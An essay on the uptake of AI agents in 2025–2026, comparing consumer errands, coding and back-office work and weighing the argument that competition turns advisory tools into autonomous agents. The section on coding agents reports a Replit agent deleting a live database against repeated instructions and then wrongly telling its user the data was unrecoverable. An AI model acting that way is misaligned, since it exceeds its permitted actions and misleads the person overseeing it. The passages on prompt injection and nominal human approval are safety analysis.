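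In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, in which the customer signs a digital record of what the agent may buy. For the bookshop, the record might permit one copy of a particular novel for up to $20. The shop can check the order against the record before accepting it and keep the record in case of a dispute. Visa followed in October with a protocol that helps shops tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots.

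These are announcements, and a long list of partners does not show that customers are buying this way. The evidence for direct connections is better, though mostly for the steps before payment. After Instant Checkout closed, seven large retailers, including Target, Best Buy and The Home Depot, were supplying products to ChatGPT through OpenAI's commerce protocol, The Keyword reports. Customers still paid on the retailers' own sites. In March 2026, Instacart was the only company whose ChatGPT app could take an order from start to finish, according to Shopifreaks.

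Direct connections also avoid bot checks, but they favour large retailers and the merchants on platforms such as Shopify, because an independent bookshop may never build one.

### How much access explains

Blocked access is a poor explanation for the early decline in agent use. In Lee's grocery test, the supermarket's website let Operator in, and the order went wrong mainly because of the agent's own mistakes. Comet's users mostly asked for help with documents, courses and research. These tasks rarely need a shop's consent, so people who stopped using an agent for them probably had another reason.

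Muse passed ten million accounts within about a month of Amazon's block, which suggests that a new agent can spread even after losing access to the largest American online shop. It might have grown faster with Amazon, but its users evidently found other shops or other uses.

Access matters more for some tasks than others. A customer who buys nearly everything from Amazon gains little from a shopping agent that cannot use the site, however capable its model. People looking for homes or jobs face a similar problem, since Zillow, Indeed and ZipRecruiter all stopped agents in ClawBench. A refusal usually does the user less harm than a wrong order, but they still have to do the task themselves after explaining it to the agent and waiting for a result.

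Bot defences should also matter more as models improve. If they caused 31 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's failures, they stopped it on about 31 of the 153 tasks. An agent that met the same blocks but made no other mistakes would finish about 80 per cent of the tasks, or between 65 and 90 per cent given the small sample. Better models may get past some CAPTCHAs, but sites can respond with stricter checks, and Amazon has shown it will block an agent by name.

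## Where have agents spread faster, and what is different there?

Coding agents gained users in 2026 much faster than browser agents had in 2025. OpenAI's Codex grew from fewer than one million weekly active users in February to five million at the end of May, whereas ChatGPT agent had fallen from four million to fewer than one million within months. Coding agents work on files that the programmer or an employer controls, so programmers don't need permission from online shops to use them.

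### Codex and ChatGPT Work

OpenAI published separate counts for Codex until the summer, then a single count for Codex and ChatGPT Work.

| Date in 2026 | Products counted | Weekly active users |
|---|---|---|
| February | Codex | Under 1 million |
| Early March | Codex | Over 1.6 million |
| End of May | Codex | 5 million |
| 21 July | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 10 million |
| 29 September | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Over 35 million |

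In *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, 董 attributes the February figure to Thibault Sottiaux, who runs Codex. The March figure comes from Fortune (2026), the May and July figures from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), and the September figure from IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

The counts before and after July measure different things. On 9 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work and moved Codex from its own app into ChatGPT's desktop app. The ten million figure counts people who used either product in a week. The Next Web points out that it is unaudited and is not a count of paying customers, company licences or agents at work. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not explain what a person had to do to count as active. Some of the new users may have been ChatGPT customers who opened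 the feature once because it appeared in their app.

OpenAI also gave people reasons to try it that month by releasing a new model, GPT-5.6, temporarily lifting the five-hour usage limit on the Plus, Business and Pro plans, and resetting everyone's allowance each time the count passed another million. So the clearest sign of demand is the five million at the end of May, which covers a single product and predates the merger.

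The September figure is about 2.9 per cent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, a total from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). ChatGPT agent peaked at 0.6 per cent. OpenAI once wanted 10 per cent, and if that goal covered all users, the company is now much closer to it but still far short.

By June 2026 about a fifth of Codex's users were knowledge workers, people who mainly produce documents and analysis rather than software. Their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). They mostly used Codex to make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) warns that OpenAI published these numbers to win back attention from Anthropic while both companies prepared to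 sell shares, but says they matched what the firm had been hearing informally.

Codex usage records in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) give a better indication of how much people rely on an agent than weekly totals do. More than 10 per cent of users ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week, and 26.6 per cent used "skills", which are saved instructions for complex jobs that people can share. The share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. People who delegate tasks that long are probably doing more than trying out a new feature.

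The researchers were all OpenAI employees or paid contractors. They found that almost everyone at OpenAI used Codex, which had largely replaced ChatGPT for work there, while use elsewhere was lower and more uneven. OpenAI's staff have unusual access to the product and work with the people who built it, so their habits are a poor predictor of how an ordinary office will use it.

Much of this growth may not involve agents operating a screen. Codex edits files and runs commands, and the 35 million include people who never turn on Work's Computer Use function. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that people want an agent to click through websites.

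### Claude Code and Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, to the general public in May 2025, two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. Anthropic has said less about its users than OpenAI has. In a February 2026 announcement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that weekly users had doubled in six weeks but didn't give the starting number. It also put Claude Code's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at over $2.5 billion. OpenAI had cut its forecast for all agent sales in 2025 to $1.4 billion. The comparison is loose because a run rate is not a year's actual sales, but one coding agent was apparently earning more than OpenAI had expected from all its agents.

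Anthropic filed the documents for its share offering on 26 October 2026. The filing is better evidence than a social media post because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in such documents. Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, notes that the filing has no updated revenue figure or user count for Claude Code.

According to the filing, people on Claude Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, who did not use Claude Code cost their employers an average of less than $75 a month in the third quarter. The top 5 per cent of the plan's Claude Code users spent about 20 times that average, or up to $1,500 a month. This compares the heaviest coders with the average office worker, so the gap between typical users must be smaller. Even so, some employers pay far more for an agent each month than the $200 OpenAI charged for Operator.

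The rest of the filing's figures cover Anthropic's whole business. 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026) reports that revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. About 80 per cent came from customers who pay by usage. The number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year grew from about 950 to more than 11,900.

Anthropic also reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900 per cent, which means that existing customers as a group spent roughly nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Customers who leave lower this rate, so it gives some evidence of continued use, which a weekly total doesn't. But growth in a few very large accounts could offset many departures. The rate also covers everything that businesses do with Claude, including running chatbots, and leaves out individual subscribers.

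Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for people who do not write code, reads files, operates applications and carries out tasks with many steps. Anthropic released a preview in January 2026. Its IPO filing describes Cowork's adoption as faster than Claude Code's at the same stage, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The size of the difference is unclear without adoption figures for either product. Cowork also had an easier start, because Anthropic had many more customers in 2026 than when it first previewed Claude Code a year earlier.

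In Anthropic's sample of 1.2 million anonymised Cowork sessions, business processes and operations accounted for 33.4 per cent of use. This included assembling reports from scattered information, making checklists for new staff and coordinating spreadsheets. Slides, documents and proposals made up another 16.4 per cent, according to 中财网's *Anthropic推Claude Cowork AI 用户多用于业务辅助任务* (2026). These tasks support a person's main job, and most produce something the person can read before anyone else sees it.

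Separate figures for Cowork may soon stop making sense, because Anthropic began merging it with ordinary chat for Pro and Max subscribers in September 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*). A user can now ask a question and then delegate a task in the same conversation.

### Evidence from people who don't sell the agents

The little independent evidence available also points to wide use among programmers. UncoverAlpha's *Anthropic's Claude Code is having its "ChatGPT" moment* (2026) cites a January 2026 survey of 99 professional developers by the University of California San Diego and Cornell University. Of these, 58 used Claude Code, 53 used GitHub Copilot and 51 used Cursor, and 29 ran several agents at once. The sample is too small to establish market shares, and developers who answer questions about agents are probably more interested in them than most developers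 are.

Another measure of agent use is their share of public pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague usually reviews before they take effect. In June 2026 Amplifying attributed 108 of 600 recent public pull requests, or 18 per cent, to Claude Code. The true share could be quite different, because the method relies on a label that programmers can remove and most companies keep their code private.

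According to a secondhand account on Enterprise DNA's company blog, Uber gave Claude Code to about 5,000 engineers in December 2025. By April, 84 per cent of them reportedly used it at least once a month, and Uber had spent its entire AI budget for the year. Monthly use is a low bar, but the spending suggests that the engineers used the agent much more than Uber had planned. Because their employer was paying, they had less reason to economise than a household with its own subscription.

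### Computer use in back offices

Businesses use agents that operate a screen, mostly for routine administration that the public never sees. The best account is a set of interviews that Serafini and colleagues published for Andreessen Horowitz in August 2026.

A data company that serves makers of packaged consumer goods runs about 15 to 20 million automated interactions a month with retailers' web portals. Scrapers, programs that collect data from web pages by following fixed instructions, handle most of them. When a retailer changes its page and a scraper breaks, an agent finds the fault and repairs it. If one interaction in 10,000 needed such a repair, agents would run only 1,500 to 2,000 times a month. Even so, the company told Serafini and colleagues that it had halved the team that maintained the scrapers and moved people to other work.

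A global IT services firm relies on agents more directly. Its 27 active workflows process about 1,500 to 2,100 IT tickets a day. A ticket is a logged request for help, for example with a lost password. Each workflow handles an average of 56 to 78 tickets a day, enough to justify the effort of setting it up and writing down the rules. The firm wants to redeploy 20 to 25 per cent of the staff on its less profitable contracts but has not yet done so.

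At a third business, an agent enters information into the recruitment system as soon as a job interview ends. The firm chose a cheap model because it was good enough. Another customer, who runs millions of automated tasks a month, did not know which model performed them. These buyers cared less about the model than about whether the whole system recovered from errors, passed a security review and showed how many hours it had saved.

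Almost none of the businesses used ChatGPT's agent mode or Claude's consumer app for this work. They built their own systems on the AI companies' APIs or bought systems from specialist suppliers. User counts for consumer products therefore exclude most business use of computer-use agents.

Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups in this field, so it has a financial interest in a favourable picture. The firm's earlier article, *The Rise of Computer Use and Agentic Coworkers* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), ends by inviting founders who build such agents to get in touch. The 2026 article does not name the businesses or give the number of interviews. The firm states that some of its information comes from companies its funds invest in, and that it has not independently verified information supplied by others. Businesses currently using agents are also the most likely to be interviewed, and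 those that tried agents and gave up may be missing.

Serafini and colleagues found no sophisticated uses among their interviewees and write that agents fail when work departs from the written procedure. A year earlier, Zhou and colleagues had judged agents too slow and expensive to compete with people, and had compared the agents to robotic process automation, older software that repeats scripted clicks. The 2026 deployments still resemble that software, except that the agent can repair the script.

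One founder told Serafini and colleagues that models had not been good enough to use in production on their own until Claude Opus 4.6 arrived in February 2026. This is one opinion from someone who sells the technology, though the date fits the rise in OSWorld scores to the human level early that year. It also fits the caution Wilson and colleagues expressed about Microsoft's agents in January. Their report came out just before the new model, so we can't use it to check the founder's claim about what happened next.

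If he was, OpenAI sold Operator to consumers a year before specialists thought such agents could work unattended. That timing would explain some of the difference between agents at home and at work. But it can't explain why coding agents succeeded, because Claude Code was already growing quickly with 2025 models.

### Errors that look like success

Serafini and colleagues describe two situations in which agents fail even at routine work, and a better model would not fully solve either.

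In the first case, nobody can easily check the result. Suppose an agent copies payment terms from contracts into a company's accounting system and reads "net 60", meaning payment within 60 days, as "net 30". Thirty days is a common term, so the record looks right, and nobody notices the mistake until the company sends an invoice with the wrong due date. A person could compare every entry with its contract, but that would take about as long as copying the terms by hand. A second model could do the comparison, but it would help only if it did not misread the same contracts.

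The second problem is delay. An agent submits a claim on an insurer's website, the site confirms receipt, and the agent stops. Two days later the insurer calls to confirm a policy number. A person who had filed the claim would answer in half a minute, but the call doesn't reach the agent, so the claim stalls. An agent that kept checking the website might notice the delay, but only if the insurer also posted its question there.

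Many consumer errands have the same weakness. The bookshop's customer may not learn that a parcel was sent to the old address until it fails to arrive.

A tax number that has to match an existing record is much easier to handle, because software can compare the two immediately and pass any mismatch to a person. The agent can then work through thousands of records while staff check only the mismatches. Serafini and colleagues say that a company saves no labour if someone has to review every output.

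### Three kinds of work compared

The table compares coding, back-office administration and consumer errands. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and there are exceptions to all of them.

| | Coding | Back-office work | Consumer errands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of checking | Tests catch many faults within minutes, though some appear only in use | Easy where two records must match, hard for a misread contract | The user has to look, and may see the mistake only on delivery |
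| Reversibility | High for saved versions of code, low for live data | A record is easy to correct, a payment or filed claim less so | High until the order, often low afterwards |
| Volume | Many tasks a day for the same person | Hundreds or thousands of similar cases | A few tasks, each different |
| Access to the system | The programmer's own files | The employer's software and some outside portals | Other companies' websites, which may block agents |
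| Who bears the loss | The programmer or employer, and users if a fault reaches them | The business, sometimes its clients | Mostly the customer |

Programmers had tools for checking and undoing work long before they had agents. Version control, which stores each saved version of a program, lets them give the agent a separate copy, see which lines it changed, and discard the copy if the work is poor. Automatic tests run the program and report where it fails, so the agent can read the reports and try again without asking anyone. On a shopping site, an agent may get no such signal when it chooses the wrong size.

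Volume matters because setting up an agent takes time. A company can spread that time over hundreds of similar cases a day, but someone booking one holiday can't.

Firms can also tolerate agents' mistakes more easily than private customers can, because a firm can weigh the mistakes against its total savings, while a customer with one wrong order sees only that order. If agents save a firm $10,000 a month and their mistakes cost $2,000, the firm is $8,000 better off and can plan for the mistakes.

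### When coding agents delete data

Coding agents have caused serious losses too. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it, deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The technology investor Jason Lemkin, who was using the agent for a project, had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The agent then told him that he could not recover the data, but he was able to restore it.

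The same month, Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that works through typed commands, destroyed some of a product manager's files. It tried to create a folder, did not detect that this had failed, and moved the files to the missing folder one by one, so each file overwrote the one before.

Both accidents happened where the usual protections were missing. Lemkin's agent could reach live data as well as the program under development, and the product manager's files had no saved versions to restore. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically. This separation limits the agent's access, so it works even if the model ignores an instruction again.

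Coding work is safe to delegate when someone has made mistakes reversible, which is usually easier for a programmer than for a shopper. Coding agents kept spreading despite the accidents, and Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between February and the end of May 2026. People evidently accept some risk of a large loss if an agent regularly saves them hours and they can limit the damage.

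### Safe errands that few people delegated

Low risk alone has not been enough for agents to catch on. Mistakes in filling a grocery basket do little harm, because the customer can check every item and remove the wrong ones before paying. But Lee needed under four minutes to fill one by hand, so an agent can't save much time.

Instant Checkout carried even less risk because shoppers made the purchase themselves. Walmart's customers still bought less often through it than on Walmart's own website, because the website was already quick and familiar.

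Office documents are harder to fit with the idea that agents spread where their work can be checked automatically. A person has to read a presentation to judge whether it is persuasive, or a market report to notice that it leaves out the main competitor. Yet knowledge workers were the fastest-growing group of Codex users, and documents were among the main things they made. The group started small, which makes fast growth easier, but more than a million people is still a significant number.

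Like code, a draft document can save hours, and it changes nothing until its author sends it. For this kind of work, those two properties seem to matter more than whether software can check the answer. In back-office work, by contrast, agents handle each case without a person, so the software has to find the errors.

Muse is an exception because many of its users shop with it, even though purchases are harder to reverse than drafts and the customer bears most of any loss. But Muse is free, and users can start by comparing prices, which doesn't commit them to buying anything.

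Coding and office work differ from errands in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Employers also often choose and pay for the agents, and programmers are used to new tools. A long personal task, such as preparing a tax return, would be a better test. A return can take an evening or more to prepare, and the taxpayer can review the draft before filing it, as with an office document. But people file only once a year, and a mistake may not surface for months. If many people came to delegate their tax returns, that would suggest that saving time and being able to review a draft matter more than volume or quick feedback.

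## Does slow uptake count against the argument that competition turns tools into agents?

The argument that economic pressure turns AI tools into agents predates all the products described above and began as a dispute about safety. Holden Karnofsky (2012), who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a small research group in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* for assuming that advanced AI would act in the world to pursue its own goals. He thought the group had overlooked a safer design.

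Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which compares routes, scores them and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide. A tool and an agent both work out which action would best serve some aim, but the tool shows the result to a person, while the agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate choosing an action from carrying it out, so Karnofsky argued that they could leave out the second step and still have something extraordinarily useful. He thought this should be the default picture of advanced AI, because nearly all software already worked that way.

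The steps are still separable, as the Chat and Work modes of OpenAI's Chrome extension show. But companies may not want to stop at the first step. Karnofsky considered the objection that developers would build agents to get ahead of their rivals, and replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed". He recommended security measures against such people, but did not claim that they would be rare.

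Gwern Branwen argued in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would make agents common. One of his two main arguments is that having a person approve every action slows everything down. He bases this on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If the person accounts for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and the AI becomes *s* times faster at the rest, the whole job becomes 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times as fast. When *h* is one half, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. A trading firm that removes the person escapes this limit, and its slower rivals lose money until they do the same.

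Gwern's other argument is that acting makes an AI more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to examine, how long to work on a problem and what to try next. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, played like a professional after learning to predict human moves, but it became better than any person only after playing against itself. User counts for browser agents are little evidence for or against this argument, because a chatbot that only gives its user advice can still behave like an agent while it works, for example by running twenty searches before answering a question.

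The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith is more cautious in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He gives three reasons to expect systems that make and carry out plans using a broad understanding of the world: they are useful, they may be the cheapest way to automate many tasks, and planning may emerge in sophisticated systems even if nobody intends it. He puts most weight on usefulness, and writes that it would be a substantial comfort if such systems turned out not to be uniquely useful. Translation, for instance, doesn't seem to need them. But he also warns that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities an AI will need for a task.

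In Carlsmith's sense, there is an incentive to build agents whenever they are the cheapest way to get what people want. If people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table that burns. Similarly, an office worker may choose Codex only because it makes good spreadsheets. Some of the growth in office workers' use of agents may therefore show little demand for agents themselves.

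He is concerned with systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as scientific research or business strategy, so poor sales of an agent that orders groceries are weak evidence of how strong the incentive to automate a laboratory is.

### Four premises

Together, these sources suggest an argument with four premises:

1. A company whose AI gives good advice about a task can make it carry out the task at modest extra cost.
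2. Delegating the task is worth more to buyers than advice, even after they count the cost of errors and oversight. This is the premise at issue.
3. Buyers notice the difference and move to companies that offer agents.
4. Companies that would otherwise lose those buyers build agents too, even where a tool that only advises would be safer, and no law or agreement stops them.

*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a recent and much shorter restatement of the argument on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and "Their users want it." Usage figures for 2025 cast some doubt on the claim about users, since most of ChatGPT agent's users left within months.

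Premise 2 compares delegation with advice, which also gets better as models improve. But even with perfect advice, a person still has to do the typing and clicking. Suppose an expense claim takes an hour, with 20 minutes to work out the rules and 40 to fill in the forms. Perfect advice removes only the first 20 minutes. Delegating the claim takes 10 minutes of instructing and checking, and if the agent fails, the employee spends another hour fixing the problem and resubmitting the claim. If the agent fails with probability *p*, delegation takes less time on average than advice when 10 + 60*p* is less than 40, or when *p* is below 50 per cent.

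The bookshop's customer needs no advice to change an address, so the alternative to delegating is doing the job by hand, and even a small error rate cancels the saving. With the same agent, premise 2 could easily be true for the expense claim but false for the address change.

### Bounded services and lists of options

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sees little practical reason to build a single general agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals. He argues that people value AI for the services it provides, and for how good, reliable and affordable those services are. Many specialised systems could provide these services, including the development of new ones.

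Drexler doesn't object to agents that do a stable, limited job. A coding agent or a system that handles IT tickets is a service in his sense, so the success of either isn't evidence against his view. He also accepts that people will probably build more ambitious agents unless someone actively prevents it, because so many people want them to exist.

His account of which decisions people hand over is more relevant to shopping. In missile defence or financial trading, speed matters so much that competition favours letting the AI decide. For slower decisions with higher stakes, an AI that could decide well could also suggest a few excellent options, and little would be lost by letting a person choose between them. A shopper who wants a kettle could likewise look at three good ones and pick one in seconds.

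Much of what people asked Comet for was this kind of help. After Instant Checkout closed, ChatGPT went back to finding products and sending shoppers to the retailer to pay. In that case, commercial pressure moved a product from acting towards advising, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

But choosing from a list of options also takes attention, which is fine for buying one kettle, but nobody wants to do it for each of 300 invoices. The person choosing may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern describes advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves, but from around 2007 players increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes just a stray mouse click. It is easy to see when the human has become the weaker partner in chess, because chess has a clear winner, but it is much harder to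 tell whether an AI would have chosen a better holiday.

### Slow diffusion where errors are costly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to change the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products built on those methods, and people's adoption of those products. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity figures, because factories first had to change their layout and working practices.

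"AI as Normal Technology" points out that many people can use a technology without using it much. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Weekly counts of agent users also don't show how much people use agents, because someone who delegates ten hours of work counts the same as someone who delegates ten minutes.

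Errors slow progress as well as adoption. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could learn by playing against itself for a few hours because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because their makers could not safely let them learn from crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor put travel booking between the two. A wrong booking is far less serious than a crash, but thousands of them would cost too much for a company to let an agent learn that way. Coding is closer to AlphaZero's games, because an agent can run a failing program repeatedly with little harm. This could help explain why agents improved sooner at coding than at errands.

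According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-authored a proposal to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. The distinction matters for premise 2, because a user who can't predict which runs will fail has to check all of them.

Their essay also challenges premise 4. They predict that market forces will favour human control because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo became the leader and Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. The evidence from browser agents is less clear. OpenAI released Atlas and Meta released Muse even though prompt injection was unsolved, and only Atlas has shut down.

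Narayanan and Kapoor come close to Gwern when they write that if a person must approve every action, either the approval becomes a formality or the product loses to a less safe one. They prefer controls that leave the agent free to work, such as monitoring, limited access, reversible actions and automatic shut-offs. If companies adopt these, mistakes will become rarer and less harmful, and buyers will have more reason to delegate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give reasons to expect agents to spread slowly, but few reasons to think they won't spread at all.

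### Weak models or a poor interface

Lee expected developers to fix Operator's slowness and inaccuracy, but he still doubted that computer-use agents would become widely used. He thought people would find using a website through an agent confusing and clumsy, with no obvious benefit. If he is right, better models will not make these products succeed.

Yu Su, who studies such agents at Ohio State University, attributes the slow uptake to the models. In *Computer Use* (2025), he estimates that many uses require an agent to complete at least about 95 per cent of tasks, whereas agents at the time completed 30 to 60 per cent on benchmarks made up mostly of simple tasks. He also points to tasks that Lee's grocery test could not cover because people never get around to them, such as claiming a small refund or appealing an insurer's decision.

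These tasks can be worth delegating even to a poor agent. Suppose a $15 refund takes 40 minutes to claim. At $30 an hour, that is $20 of someone's time, so claiming it isn't worthwhile. An agent that needs $3 in attention and running costs and succeeds half the time recovers $7.50 per claim on average, a gain of $4.50. A failed claim loses only the $3. OpenAI's example of a dot requesting a refund on a television is one such task. Su works on these agents and has reason to be hopeful about them, and he gives no figures on how many people want such help.

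Muse uses direct connections as well as websites, so its early popularity may not count against Lee. People might enjoy delegating tasks but dislike watching an agent click through an online shop. In that case, Lee could be right about the interface even if Gwern is right that competition turns tools into agents.

If weak models caused the delay, it doesn't count against the argument's long-run prediction. Gwern expected people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", and Operator clearly was. He also acknowledged that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop adoption, though he thought the competitive pressure would remain.

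This defence can explain away any result. A fair test of premise 2 for a given task requires an agent that is about as fast and reliable as a person, costs little and can access the necessary websites. If people who have such an agent still prefer to ask for advice and do the task themselves, the premise is false for that task. GPT-6 Astra came close to human speed on short desktop tasks in autumn 2026, but agents had not reached that point on long jobs or on shopping sites that block them.

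### Three readings of the claim

The claim that competition turns tools into agents can mean at least three things, and each leads to different predictions.

| Reading | Consumer errands | Coding | Back-office work | After the capability gains of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentization is automatic and fast | Most users switch soon after launch | Most users switch soon after launch | Firms switch as soon as agents are on sale | Use rises quickly in all three |
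| It comes where errors are cheap or easily caught | Slow, except for tasks such as watching prices or claiming refunds | Early, because tests catch many faults | Early where software can compare records, slow where it can't | Use rises most in coding and drafting, and in purchases once someone limits the loss |
| It comes everywhere eventually | Possibly very late | No date | No date | Use rises over time, in no particular order |

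The decline of ChatGPT agent is a serious problem for the first reading. Defenders of that reading could say that the delay should be measured only from when capable models arrive. In that case, the use of agents for errands should catch up with their use for coding within a year or so of the 2026 gains. Muse's early numbers are compatible with that, but they cover only a few weeks.

The second reading correctly predicts that people would use agents for coding before errands. So does the rival explanation that AI companies put more effort into coding because their own staff write code and because tests make it easy to train models on coding. The second reading also holds only if the harm from errors is small compared with the time saved.

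Widespread use of agents for work where errors are expensive and hard to spot would distinguish the second reading from the third. If many firms had agents copy payment terms from contracts without finding a better way to check the entries, how cheap or visible errors are would no longer explain where agents spread.

The third reading is the hardest to test because it sets no deadline. It would still be wrong about a task if agents became cheap and clearly better than people at it, and people kept them as advisers for decades anyway. This is most likely to happen with the senior decision-makers Drexler describes, who choose among options that AI suggests.

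### Companies built agents before users wanted them

*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI, but judged that Gwern was winning because people were turning chatbots into agents as fast as possible. This evidence concerns only what developers were doing, while premises 2 and 3 are about buyers. At the time, the main commercial browser agents did not yet exist.

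The evidence on supply grew stronger when OpenAI and Meta both launched new general agents after ChatGPT agent had lost most of its users.

Companies may build agents for customers they expect to have later, or because they fear a rival will do so first. Premise 4 can therefore hold for years before premise 2 does, as long as investors or other products cover the losses. The fact that companies keep building agents is good evidence of competitive pressure, but weak evidence that users are better off delegating.

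Companies can also give agents to people who never chose them, as OpenAI has done with Dots for its Enterprise customers. Muse has a free version, so its popularity shows that people will use an agent at no charge, but not that they would pay what it costs to run. Employers' spending on Claude Code is better evidence of demand.

An agent that nobody uses does little harm, but a company that has built one can offer it to hundreds of millions of people in a single update. Slow uptake in one year therefore gives little assurance about safety in the next.

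### Two forecasts from 2025

In January 2025, Altman predicted that agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The Information judged him overly optimistic, citing ChatGPT agent's missed goals. But OpenAI sold that product to individual subscribers, partly for private errands, and Altman's forecast was about companies.

He was nearly right about programming. Claude Code's revenue by February 2026 suggests that many employers had adopted it in 2025 or very soon after. He was too early about office work on a screen, if the founder was right in telling Serafini and colleagues that models became good enough only in February 2026. Neither the revenue nor the founder's account shows how much companies' output changed, since a firm can spend heavily on agents and produce little more than before.

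*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, was closer. Its section on mid-2025, titled "Stumbling Agents", describes personal assistants that order food or add up a budget but struggle to attract many users, while agents for coding and research begin to change those professions. This is roughly what happened. Kokotajlo and colleagues had already seen Operator struggle when they wrote the scenario, but they correctly expected its successors to do little better with the public.

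Because that forecast was right, slow uptake is less informative than it seems. The essay *Lab vs. Life* describes *AI 2027* as the most detailed public model of a rapid transformation by AI, and presents Narayanan and Kapoor as making the contrasting case for slow change. Both sides foresaw that unreliability would hold back agents in 2025, so slow uptake that year can't help us choose between their views.

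In *AI 2027*, coding agents speed up AI research, and the remaining weaknesses disappear within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to take decades to adapt, even if the models improve quickly. Codex and Work have gained weekly users quickly compared with the spread of electricity, but those counts don't show how many hours of work people delegated to them.

### Supervised and autonomous agents

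A supervised agent, whose user approves each important step, is weaker evidence of a shift from tools to agents than one that works alone. An agent that fills in an order form and waits for the customer to press "Buy" is close to Karnofsky's tool, because it works out an action and displays it, and a person still decides. According to the argument from competition, this human decision will disappear because it takes time.

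Suppose ten million people let an agent fill in forms but always read and submit the forms themselves. This would support premise 1, since the agent can do most of the work, but it would leave premise 2 open. It would show that people like having less to type, but not that they would accept the agent's errors without checking its work. One million people letting an agent pay their bills overnight would be stronger evidence for premise 2.

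An agent isn't supervised just because a person is formally involved. Carlsmith notes that if the human part of a process doesn't meaningfully constrain what the system does, it may not matter whether a human or an AI performs that part. In practice, a customer who approves every order without reading it has an autonomous agent. To tell supervised agents from autonomous ones, we would need to know how often users reject or change what an agent proposes.

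Some products have become more autonomous. Anthropic's browser extension requires fewer approvals, and Codex works on longer tasks. Many programmers still review the finished code before it takes effect, so they control the result but no longer the steps. Their use of coding agents is stronger evidence that tools are turning into agents than a shopper approving each purchase, but weaker evidence than a household letting an agent pay its bills without asking.
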